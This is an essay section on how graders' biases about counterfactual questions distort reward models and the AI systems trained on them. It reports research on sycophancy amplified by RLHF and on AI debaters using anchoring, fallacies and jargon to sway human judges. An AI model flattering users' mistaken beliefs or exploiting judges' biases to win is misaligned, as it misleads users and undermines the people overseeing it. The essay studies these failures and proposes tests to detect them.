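Ease of imagining may matter less than psychologists once thought. In *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts*, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard asked people to remember one event and imagine four different alternatives to it in turn. In their second experiment, 332 participants rated the first alternative 0.38 points more plausible than the fourth on a five-point scale. They also rated it more vivid, but not significantly easier to imagine. The same researchers make a stronger claim in the title of a later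 article, *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (2026). The earlier experiment doesn't rule out a small role for difficulty, since participants rated the fourth alternative 0.13 points harder to imagine than the first, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.27.

### Imagining the same thing again

Repeatedly imagining an alternative to a past event can make it seem less plausible. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, analysed the answers of 30 undergraduates who had each imagined 90 alternatives to events in their lives. The next day, the students imagined half of them three times, took a break, and then imagined and rated all 90. They rated the repeated alternatives as less plausible, although they had become easier to imagine and more detailed.

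Earlier experiments had found the opposite for future events, which people think are more likely the more often they imagine them. Stanley and colleagues suggest that this is because people have nothing real to compare a future event with, whereas people who repeatedly imagine an alternative past keep noticing ways it differs from what happened. They claim partial support for this explanation because their participants found alternatives with better outcomes less plausible if they had thought of them before the study. But the correlation they report seems to run the other way, and their description of the novelty scale labels both ends 1, so this evidence is hard to use.

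If the pattern holds for graders, the time they spend on a reply will affect its grade. A grader who skims "he would have been alive a year later" may accept it, while one who pictures that year several times will notice that he would have needed effective drugs and a heart that kept working. These conditions are relevant because the man's survival depended on them. The grader may also picture details such as a holiday he would have taken, but any different year would contain details like that, so they shouldn't lower the grade.

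### How far people let hidden circumstances change

Mathematical models of these judgments describe more precisely what people keep similar. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, who usually takes 20 to 30 minutes to drive to work but took 40 today. If he had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would he have taken? His typical time is about 25 minutes, and 39 would be closest to what happened. The paper's theory predicts that people will give an answer in between, such as 33.

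People may prefer 33 simply because it is near 40. Or they may infer from the slow drive that traffic was heavy, imagine a day when it was still fairly heavy, and work out the time from that. To tell these explanations apart, Quillien and colleagues invented an animal that eats between one and ten berries a day and showed participants 40 days of records. In the main condition, participants learned that an enzyme makes the animal eat either very little or a great deal. They then considered a day when it ate one berry and said how many it would have eaten if it had eaten more than one.

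If people only wanted an answer close to the one berry the animal actually ate, they would favour two or three. But participants who learned that the enzyme caused the eating gave extra weight to very large amounts as well as small ones. An animal that ate one berry probably has the enzyme, and animals with the enzyme eat either very little or a lot. These participants kept the inferred cause close to reality, which sometimes moved their answer away from the actual number of berries. Participants who learned that eating caused the enzyme, or that the two were unrelated, showed little or none of this pattern. The three conditions had 207 participants in total, after the team excluded people who had failed to learn the records.

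Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published the theory behind this experiment in 2015. It modifies Pearl's three-step procedure, which keeps the inferred hidden circumstances fixed while changing the antecedent. Lucas and Kemp propose that people keep them only partly. A number between 0 and 1, the stability parameter $s$, sets how much:

$$p_{\text{imagined}} = s \times p_{\text{after}} + (1 - s) \times p_{\text{before}}.$$

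Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability of a hidden circumstance before one learns what happened, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is its probability afterwards. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, explain it with a person who cooks bacon and sets off the smoke alarm. Smoke triggers the alarm only under the right conditions, such as the absence of a strong draught, and these hold 67% of the time. Once the alarm has gone off, the chance that they held today rises to 91%. With $s = 0.5$, the person imagines alternatives as if the chance were

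$$0.5 \times 0.91 + 0.5 \times 0.67 = 0.79.$$

With $s = 1$, the formula gives Pearl's result. With $s = 0$, the person ignores what happened and answers as if the question were about any day.

Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students at New York University how four hormones in mice affect one another. The students answered questions about an unknown mouse, such as how likely it was to have hormone A if it lacked hormone B. Later they saw a particular mouse's hormones and answered the same questions as counterfactuals. Their median $s$ was 0.264, so what they saw shifted their beliefs about the hidden circumstances only about a quarter as far as Pearl's procedure would. A few students had an $s$ above 0.75, while about a fifth were best fit by a model that did not use the actual mouse's hormones.

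Rehder and colleagues also tested models of how people arrive at such answers. In the most successful one, people start from the hidden circumstances they have inferred and mentally sample a limited number of variations on them, so their answers stay near the starting point. This model fitted about as well as Lucas and Kemp's. Both closely reproduced the average counterfactual judgments (a correlation of about 0.95) but were much less accurate for individual students (0.64), so an estimate of one person's $s$ is rough.

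The heart patient shows how much the differences could matter. In the invented figures from the section on hindsight bias, the chance that he was frail rose from 20% before the operation to 75% after his death.

| Stability ($s$) | Imagined chance that he was frail | Chance of being alive a year later without the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores his death) | 20% | 88% |
| 0.264 (the median student) | 35% | 83% |
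| 0.5 | 48% | 78% |
| 1 (Pearl's procedure) | 75% | 69% |

A grader who reasoned like the median student would expect 83% and think the correct reply, 69%, too pessimistic, even knowing that the man had died. Hindsight bias predicts the opposite error. But the students were judging mice they had no feelings about, from rules they had just learned, and they had no dramatic story to explain. A grader who has read about a death may react more strongly, and no experiment here shows whether hindsight bias would then outweigh the students' error.

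It is sometimes right to let hidden circumstances vary. If John had driven to work on a different day, the traffic would have been different too, so someone imagining that drive would be right to let the traffic vary. But declining an operation doesn't change a man's heart, so whatever we learn about his heart from his death should carry over in full to the counterfactual. People seem to treat some circumstances as more stable than others. In the berry experiment, the best-fitting model gave the enzyme a stability of 0.64 and the other unknown influences on eating only 0.09.

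### Where intuition does well

People judge counterfactuals well when they understand how things work and can see everything that matters. Gerstenberg's experiments with colliding balls include two clips in which ball A hits ball B in the same way and B doesn't go through a gate. Without A, B would have gone through the gate in the first clip, but something else would have blocked it in the second. Viewers judged that A had prevented B from going through only in the first clip. Their answers depended on where B would have gone without the collision, which the experimenter knows.

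In Gerstenberg's model, the randomness in people's simulations starts when imagined and real events diverge. If ball B misses the gate in three of four simulated runs without ball A, the model gives a 75% probability that A caused B to go in. The same approach predicts judgments in simple social scenes, such as whether one character, by moving a box, helped another reach a star in time.

These scenes last seconds and follow rules that viewers know or can quickly learn, and hardly anything that matters is hidden. The heart patient's case differs in all these ways, so good performance on the ball scenes is little reason to trust graders' intuitions about him.

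Even with the balls, people's views about causes can differ from their counterfactual judgments. In another clip, A hits B, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. Viewers judged that E would have gone in without B, yet still considered B somewhat responsible. A grader could similarly credit a reply for naming something that contributed to the man's death, such as the strain of surgery, even if the reply is wrong about whether he would otherwise have lived.

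### Experts with theories to protect

Historical questions rarely have such clear rules, and the people who know most about them often have theories of their own. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Some explain events with a covering law, a general rule from which the outcome is supposed to follow, such as "nuclear powers don't go to war with each other." Experts strongly committed to such a law who also preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly turned out differently.

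In earlier work, Philip Tetlock described how experts defend their theories against such claims. They can deny that the antecedent could have happened, deny that the consequence would have followed, or accept the claim but insist that it doesn't matter for the theory. Suppose an AI system replies that an American air strike on Cuba in October 1962 would probably have led to nuclear war. A grader who believes in deterrence could object that President Kennedy would never have ordered the strike, or that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would have backed down. The question supposes that the strike happened, so only the second objection addresses it, and that objection may be right.

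Rejecting close calls can be reasonable, because people who know good evidence for a law should think exceptions less likely. Tetlock and Lebow's finding is a correlation, so it can't show whether the theory shaped the judgments or the judgments shaped the theory. The warning sign would be experts accepting loosely supported counterfactuals that help their theory while demanding proof for those that threaten it. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) cites Tetlock's earlier work for the view that people are free to imagine alternatives that fit what they already believe.

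Tetlock and Lebow also found that when experts considered the alternatives to what had happened in more detail, they gave those alternatives more probability, and made the arithmetic error of giving all the possible outcomes probabilities that summed to more than one. In an invented example, an expert thinks a crisis had a 75% chance of ending peacefully and a 25% chance of ending in violence. Asked separately about a local clash, a wider conventional war and a nuclear war, the same expert gives 20%, 15% and 5%. The violent outcomes now add up to 40%, which brings the total to 115%. At least one figure must be too high, but we can't tell which from the total.

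A grader may make the same mistake when reading a reply that lists several routes to war. The grader pictures each route separately, and war as a whole then seems more likely than if the reply had mentioned it once. Repeated imagining has been found to lower plausibility, but in a different task. The students went over a single version of an event in their own lives, whereas the experts divided a broad possibility into several specific ones. Detail might therefore raise the grade of an AI system's reply if it adds new routes to the result, and lower it if it dwells on one.

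### Falsehoods that could have been true

Political loyalty can affect which counterfactuals people believe and what they excuse because of them. Behavioral Scientist's *When We Don’t Find Lying Immoral* recounts that when journalists challenged Donald Trump's claim that his inauguration crowd was the largest ever, his spokespeople implied that it would have been bigger with nicer weather or looser security. Better weather might well have brought a bigger crowd, but that doesn't make the original claim true.

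Effron (2018), in *It could have been true*, tested whether imagining how a falsehood could have been true softens people's moral judgments. The 2,783 American participants read claims that they knew to be false. *How not to mind if someone is lying* (Bownds, 2018) reports that some of the claims appealed to Trump's supporters and others to his opponents. When a falsehood suited participants' politics, imagining how it could have been true led them to judge it less unethical to tell. They also thought better of the character of a politician who told it, and thought he deserved less punishment. When the falsehood didn't suit their politics, the effect was smaller and less reliable, partly because they doubted that it could have been true.

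Those doubts matter most for grading because they are judgments about whether a counterfactual is plausible. Attendance at comparable events in good and bad weather would be some evidence about the inauguration crowd, whichever party a grader supports. Effron's result suggests that graders would still divide by party on a reply about the weather, though nobody would see the division in a pool of graders with similar politics.

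Effron's participants rated how wrong it was to tell a falsehood, not how accurate a counterfactual answer was. Still, a developer has reason to watch for replies that misstate what happened and then add a plausible "it would have happened if...", because graders who like the conclusion may forgive the false statement.

### Whether graders' intuitions define the right answer

So far, this section has treated graders' impressions as fallible guesses about something independent of them, but there is a philosophical reason to doubt that. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, the truth of a counterfactual depends on similarity between possible worlds. No instrument measures that similarity, so it seems that only human judgment can settle it. If people find counterfactuals plausible when the imagined world seems similar to ours, they appear to be applying the same standard that makes the claims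 true. Graders who do this would be no more mistaken than a fluent speaker who calls a two-metre man tall. Quillien and colleagues concede something similar about John's drive, saying it is unclear whether a normatively correct answer exists.

Lewis used similarity to explain what counterfactual statements mean. Stanley and colleagues distinguish that from their own use of it, as a hypothesis about how people judge plausibility. People could judge by similarity and still attend to the wrong similarities.

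Lewis thought that casual impressions of similarity were the wrong standard. The philosopher Kit Fine had raised a problem using the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. We would accept this claim, but a world in which he presses the button and a faulty wire prevents the launch looks much more like ours than a devastated world does, so overall resemblance seems to give the wrong answer. Lewis replied that what matters is preserving the laws of nature and exactly matching actual history as far as possible. Rough resemblance after the button is pressed counts for little or nothing. The faulty wire would require an extra departure from the laws and produce only rough resemblance, because Nixon would still remember pressing the button.

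By this standard, the counterfactual should keep the patient's heart and arteries as they were before the operation, but his death in both worlds does not count in favour of "he would have died anyway". A grader who finds that claim plausible because its ending resembles the real one has misjudged similarity in Lewis's sense.

The experiments on attention support the same reply. A man's chance of surviving a year on medication doesn't depend on whether a reader thinks about how two imagined years differ or about what they share, but the reader's sense of plausibility does. Someone who thinks intuition sets the standard can answer that which similarities count legitimately depends on context. In W. V. Quine's example, one speaker says that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. The first holds the weapons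 of the 1950s fixed, and the second holds Caesar's knowledge fixed. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. But once a developer has stated that the patient would have had the same heart and taken a certain drug, whether he would have survived no longer depends on context.

Once people have chosen the alternative to consider, the answer depends on facts about the world. Ball B's path depends on its speed and direction. The patient's chances depend on how men with his heart disease fare on the drug, and hospitals have records of such men. If a bakery raised its prices, its sales at the old price would have depended on how its customers respond to prices, and its earlier sales are evidence of that. In these cases, people's sense of what sounds right has no influence on what would have followed.

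Historical records can also provide facts of this sort. Some scholars argue that Hitler would have held back if Britain and France had shown they were willing to fight. Historians have searched German documents to find out when, if ever, he became impossible to deter. The evidence may not settle the question, but it can make some answers much less credible, however persuasive they sound.

The objection still holds where no such facts exist. No document could show which weapons Caesar would have chosen in Korea until someone decides how much he is supposed to know, and no archive could show whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. On such questions, grades can only reflect how graders prefer to fill the gap. The question about John's drive is easier to fix. If it stated how much lighter the traffic would have been, his times on similar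 days would give a reasonable estimate.

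## What biased grades do when they select or train AI models

In 1998, daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) uses this case to ask AI models what would have happened without the fines. The accurate answer is that fewer parents would have been late, perhaps because the fine turned a moral duty into a price that parents were willing to pay. Most people expect a fine to discourage lateness, so this is a counter-intuitive item, meaning that its well-established answer contradicts what most graders expect. A grader who doesn't know the study will probably prefer a reply that predicts more lateness without the fines.

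One such choice does little harm, but the errors that graders share become part of the reward.

### From a grader's choice to a reward

Developers usually interpret graders' choices between two replies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$. It assumes that the chance of a grader choosing reply $A$ over reply $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

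$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The difference equals the log-odds of choosing $A$, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that graders choose $A$ and the chance that they don't. A difference of 0 means that graders choose $A$ half the time, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2.5 means 92%. The developer adjusts the reward model until the chances implied by its scores match the graders' choices as closely as possible. This process uses no information about which replies were accurate beyond the graders' choices.

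Suppose graders give a reply 1.0 points for being accurate and 1.5 for fitting intuition (invented numbers), and each comparison pairs an accurate reply with an inaccurate one. When the accurate answer is intuitive, the accurate reply scores 2.5 and the inaccurate one scores 0. When it is counter-intuitive, as in the question about the fines, the accurate reply scores 1.0 and the inaccurate one scores 1.5.

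| Question | Score of accurate reply | Score of inaccurate reply | Difference | Graders choose accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Counter-intuitive | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

If a quarter of the questions are counter-intuitive, graders choose the accurate reply 79% of the time overall. Even so, a reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the accurate reply about the daycare fines below the inaccurate one.

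### Why the usual checks miss the fault

A developer who worries about careless graders might have nine people judge each comparison and go with the majority. If the nine judge independently, the majority picks the accurate reply more than 99.9% of the time on intuitive questions but only 22% of the time on counter-intuitive ones. On the counter-intuitive questions, each grader is more likely to be wrong than right, and voting magnifies whichever tendency is stronger. With 101 graders, the majority would be right on fewer than 1% of them. Overall accuracy still rises from 79% with one grader to 81% with nine, so the extra graders appear to have helped.

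Graders who work under the same conditions are not fully independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) illustrate the effect with a workforce of 1,000 people in groups of 200. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, each answer counts $1/(1 + 199 \times 0.1) = 1/20.9$ as much as an independent one, so the 1,000 people provide as much information as 48 independent graders. This correlation makes the average grade less precise but does not change its average error, while a bias that pushes most graders in one direction remains even if they never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about graders distressed by the material they review. They present the idea as a hypothesis and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among graders of AI replies. The distinction between correlation and shared bias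 applies equally to hindsight bias.

Graders can agree more often while becoming less accurate. With the invented weights, two graders who judge the same comparison agree 78% of the time. Doubling the weight on intuition to 3.0 raises agreement to 92%, but overall accuracy falls to 77%, and the graders choose the accurate reply on only 12% of counter-intuitive questions. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would think the graders had improved.

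Developers also check a reward model by testing whether it predicts graders' choices on comparisons held back from training. If those choices come from the same biased graders, the check will favour a biased reward model. A reward model that always preferred the accurate reply would match 79% of the held-back choices. One that preferred whichever reply graders usually pick would match 85%, because graders picked the inaccurate reply in 62% of counter-intuitive comparisons.

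The same fault can lead a developer to release the wrong model. Suppose one model always answers accurately and another always gives the intuitive answer. On intuitive questions, the two models give the same answer and graders split evenly between them. But the accurate model loses most of the comparisons on counter-intuitive questions, so it wins only 47% overall. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

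Calculating any of these accuracy figures requires knowing the right answers. For open-ended questions such as those Wang and colleagues collected, a developer can't calculate even the average accuracy.

### What happens when a developer optimises the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which an AI system writes several replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the system writes four replies to each question, and each reply has a 60% chance of being accurate whether the question is intuitive or counter-intuitive. On a counter-intuitive question, inaccurate replies score higher, so the developer gets an accurate reply only if all four are accurate, which happens $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of the time. On an intuitive question, accurate replies score higher, so one accurate reply is enough, and the system writes at least one 97%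 of the time.

Developers can also train the system to write replies that score highly, while limiting how far it departs from the original. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability $\pi_0(y)$ of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

The odds of an accurate reply therefore change by a factor of $e^{2.5\beta}$ on intuitive questions and $e^{-0.5\beta}$ on counter-intuitive ones, where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises.

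| Optimisation strength ($\beta$) | Accuracy on intuitive questions | Accuracy on counter-intuitive questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 95% | 48% | 83% |
| 2 | over 99% | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 17% | 79% |

A developer who tracked overall accuracy would see a large improvement while the system got steadily worse at the questions on which people most need correcting. The average reward also rises with every increase in $\beta$, even the last, which lowers overall accuracy.

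Small biases can matter too. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of grades come from people whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points, so graders as a whole choose one kind of reply 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward difference is only 0.12, but with $\beta = 10$ it would multiply the odds of such a reply by 3.3 and turn an even split into 77% against 23%.

Actual training is more complicated than the table. A reward model predicts from the text which replies graders would like, so it may learn that they like confident answers or familiar explanations and apply this to questions no grader has seen. The table also assumes that the reward model reproduces graders' preferences perfectly, in which case it would pick up all of their shared bias along with everything else they know.

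### Sycophancy, where researchers have measured the effect

The best-studied example of graders' preferences distorting a reward is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy tends to increase with a model's size. In 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Neither study showed how a preference in the data becomes a stronger tendency in the trained system.

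In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training increases a behaviour when, among the replies the original system would write, those that show it have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training optimises for it. Training can strengthen a tendency that the reward favours, but the bias has to come from the reward. They trace this bias to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. The bias depends on the average log-odds across these comparisons, not on which reply usually wins. If graders prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs and only 10% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds favour correction, even though the agreeing reply wins most of the pairs.

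Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. On 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing replies had a higher average score. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training.

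These results show that training on human preferences can affect truthfulness differently from question to question, as in the example with the invented weights. They don't show that it always makes a system less truthful, because the reward models favoured correction on most questions. They also confirm part of the argument about counterfactual grading, that optimisation makes a type of error more common when a reward model scores it above its correction.

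Users can also invite sycophancy in their counterfactual questions. Suppose the heart patient's daughter writes, "He would still be alive if he'd refused the operation, wouldn't he?" A reply that simply agrees may please a grader because it comforts her and because the grader, too, finds it easy to picture the man without the operation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also grades the replies, since that person will share any misconception in it.

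One proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such replies more common. In the daycare example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for replies that fit intuition would cancel the inaccurate reply's advantage, and the system's accuracy on counter-intuitive questions would stay at 60% instead of falling. Accurate replies would still be ahead by 2.0 on intuitive questions. Detecting which replies to penalise is difficult, because a detector will make mistakes and training against it may teach the system to exploit them.

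### Preferences that graders do not hold firmly

Graders' choices are also less stable than the Bradley-Terry model might suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI replies and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One person chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is linked with the planet Venus, then after a swap praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it in people choosing between photographs of faces.

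In ordinary grading, nobody swaps the replies and the developer records the grader's original choice, so choice blindness casts doubt on graders' explanations without showing that the recorded choices are wrong. A grader who prefers "he would have died anyway" because the man died may sincerely give a sensible medical reason, and the developer would learn nothing from it about the outcome's effect on the choice. Another of Wu's results bears more directly on the choices. Participants matched the existing labels in a widely used set of comparisons only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

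Wu also tested how much bad data it takes to damage a reward model, by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of the training comparisons. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected replies halved once Wu had swapped 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information, and choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies did no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of replies grew.

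The damage from grading errors depends on which comparisons they affect. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that had been hardest to tell apart, the reward models lost nearly all their ability to distinguish good replies from bad. Swapping the clearest 30% did much less damage. Comparisons between counterfactual answers may often be hard, such as when two replies put the heart patient's chance of having lived at 69% and 88%. In the example with the invented weights, graders choose the inaccurate reply in 21% of all comparisons, and nearly three-quarters of these errors fall on the quarter of questions that are counter-intuitive. Unlike Wu's random swaps, these errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

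Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some grades do not reflect a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers, now known as non-attitudes, when asked the same political question months apart. People who have no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others weigh real considerations but form their view on the spot, so the wording of the question can change it. People choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die, and wording could similarly affect how they respond to the heart patient's 8%.

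Ghafouri and colleagues tested two sets of human ratings of AI systems for inconsistency. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would largely have averaged out. The raters were judging harm, which depends on people's values in a way that the effect of a daycare fine doesn't, so the size of the shift may not carry over to counterfactual questions.

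A consistent grader can still be wrong. Someone who always thinks that people who died would have died anyway will pass every test of stability. In the example with the invented weights, a grader who gives intuition a weight of 3.0 would repeat a choice 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a grader who gives it 1.5. A developer who kept only the most consistent graders would therefore keep the more biased one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem: one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. Similarly, someone grading the reply to the patient's daughter could be grading its kindness.

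Developers sometimes replace human graders with AI models, which have their own weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, to choose between replies and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. But removing the models' written reasoning from the conversation made some of them much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 52%. In a separate test, Wu told models correctly what they had chosen but pressed them to change their minds. Among the 13 models for which this test was clean, the median model gave way 91% of the time.

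### How close the evidence comes to counterfactual answers

No published experiment seems to have measured hindsight bias, outcome bias or the exceptionality effect in people who grade an AI system's counterfactual answers. Lehner and Yeo only predicted that hindsight would distort doctors' counterfactual judgments. The claim that these biases get into reward models is therefore an inference from evidence that people show the biases when they judge decisions and stories, and that reward models pick up preferences that graders share.

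He's study covers the right kind of question, though it tests AI models as answerers. He chose 40 policies whose effects researchers had estimated with randomised trials or comparable methods, so the answers concern average effects, not single cases. He classified each finding as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered each question ten times under each of five prompts. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% were correct.

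He concludes that intuitiveness is the "dominant factor" in whether models answer correctly, but the results do not support this. In 26 of the cases, models had to say whether something would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. They were right 68.2% of the time when the finding was obvious, 72.9% when it was ambiguous and 69% when it was counter-intuitive. The other 14 cases asked a yes-or-no question, and models answered 98.7% of them correctly. But the right answer to all 14 was "no", so a model that always said no would have had a perfect score. Thirteen of the 14 were counter-intuitive, which raised models' overall accuracy on counter-intuitive cases to roughly 87%, higher than on obvious ones.

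As statistical support for the claim, He reports that differences between cases make up 67% of the variation left unexplained by an analysis that already took intuitiveness into account. The 67% therefore measures how much cases differ for other reasons, such as how complicated the policy is or how the question is worded.

He's averages for the 26 harder questions allow a comparison of the eight counter-intuitive cases with the other 18.

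| Prompt | Counter-intuitive cases | Obvious and ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Fill in a structured analysis | 85% | 98% |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 65% | 48% |
| Respond to analysts who claim the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and by 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He infers that a model's reasoning often starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. That is plausible, but it rests on eight cases. Models averaged about 79% on six of them, but only 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on the effect of laws allowing people to carry concealed guns. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the effect of the gun laws, so some of the answers marked wrong there may be right.

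Taking the majority of each model's ten answers raised accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. But the best model, GPT-5.2, answered 94.5% of these questions correctly.

The human results may be the most useful part for a developer. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the outcomes of all 40 cases without seeing the answers. The economist got 65% right, and the other two got 63% each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The paper cites this figure to support its classification of cases by intuitiveness, but the three people were predicting outcomes, not judging how surprising they were. The figure does show that educated people often disagree about what would have happened without a policy. GPT-5.2 scored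 96.3% overall. If people like these had to choose between its replies and a weaker model's without looking anything up, they would sometimes reject a correct answer because they believed a wrong one.

Three people are too few to show whether human errors cluster on counter-intuitive cases, as the example with the invented weights assumes, and He gives only their overall accuracy. They also were not grading replies. A good reply about the daycare fines would describe the study, and a grader might believe it. If so, the weight that graders put on intuition could be much smaller than 1.5.

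Persuasive replies can also mislead. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had people rate how plausible an answer was, from impossible to very likely. Some saw the answer alone, and others saw it with arguments for it, against it, or both, all written by language models. The arguments swayed the ratings. This helps when the argument is sound, but an AI system that learns to write convincing arguments for whichever answer scores highest will make that answer seem more plausible whether or not it is accurate.

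Graders' labels depend partly on events they only imagine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can reach its destination along the edge of a cliff or by a longer, safer route. A grader who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short route, while one who doubts its abilities will imagine it going over the edge. In their experiment, people's beliefs about what an AI system could do changed which behaviour they preferred, and a simple intervention changed those beliefs. A grader with outcome bias would favour the cliff road because the car arrived safely. Training on that preference could teach the car to take a risk it cannot handle.

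### People who judge AI debates

Some researchers hope to help graders by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can defeat this method. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each judged one debate without having read the original story.

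In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side might return to its opening claims to anchor the judge's view, slip in logical fallacies, use professional-sounding jargon, or say more. These changes shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four techniques also favoured the rewritten side, by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these shifts was significant by itself. The rewritten side gained whether or not it was accusing the real culprit, so rewarding a system for winning would encourage it to learn these techniques even when it was wrong.

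The figure probably overstates what ordinary debates would show. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the experiment shows that people are vulnerable to those techniques but not that training would produce them.

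Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a technique, and they chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%). This fits the idea that noticing a trick helps people resist it, although careful readers may just be better at both noticing tricks and solving mysteries.

Liu and colleagues also report that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order never varied within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in two others, and the first two stories may just have been easier to solve.

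The mysteries are closer to counterfactual questions than most tasks used to test graders, because people had to use incomplete evidence to reconstruct events they could not observe. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. Again, this may partly reflect the stories, since some mysteries offer better physical evidence than others.

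## How to test a grading process for these biases

A developer can test its graders for these biases by running the psychologists' experiments on them. The developer takes a case and an AI system's reply, writes two versions of the case that differ in one respect, and randomly assigns each grader to one version. Both groups grade the identical reply, so any difference between their grades comes from the change in the case or from chance.

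### Four tests

| Bias | One version | The other version | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | The heart patient died in surgery | No information about how the operation went | Shift in the estimated probability, minus the justified update |
| Outcome bias | He died in surgery | He recovered | Difference in the reply's average mark |
| Exceptionality effect | Mr. Jones died on a road he rarely took | He died on the road he took every day | Difference in the share of graders who prefer the reply that names the road |
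| Reliance on intuition | Questions whose established answer most people expect | Counter-intuitive items | Difference in how often graders choose the accurate reply |

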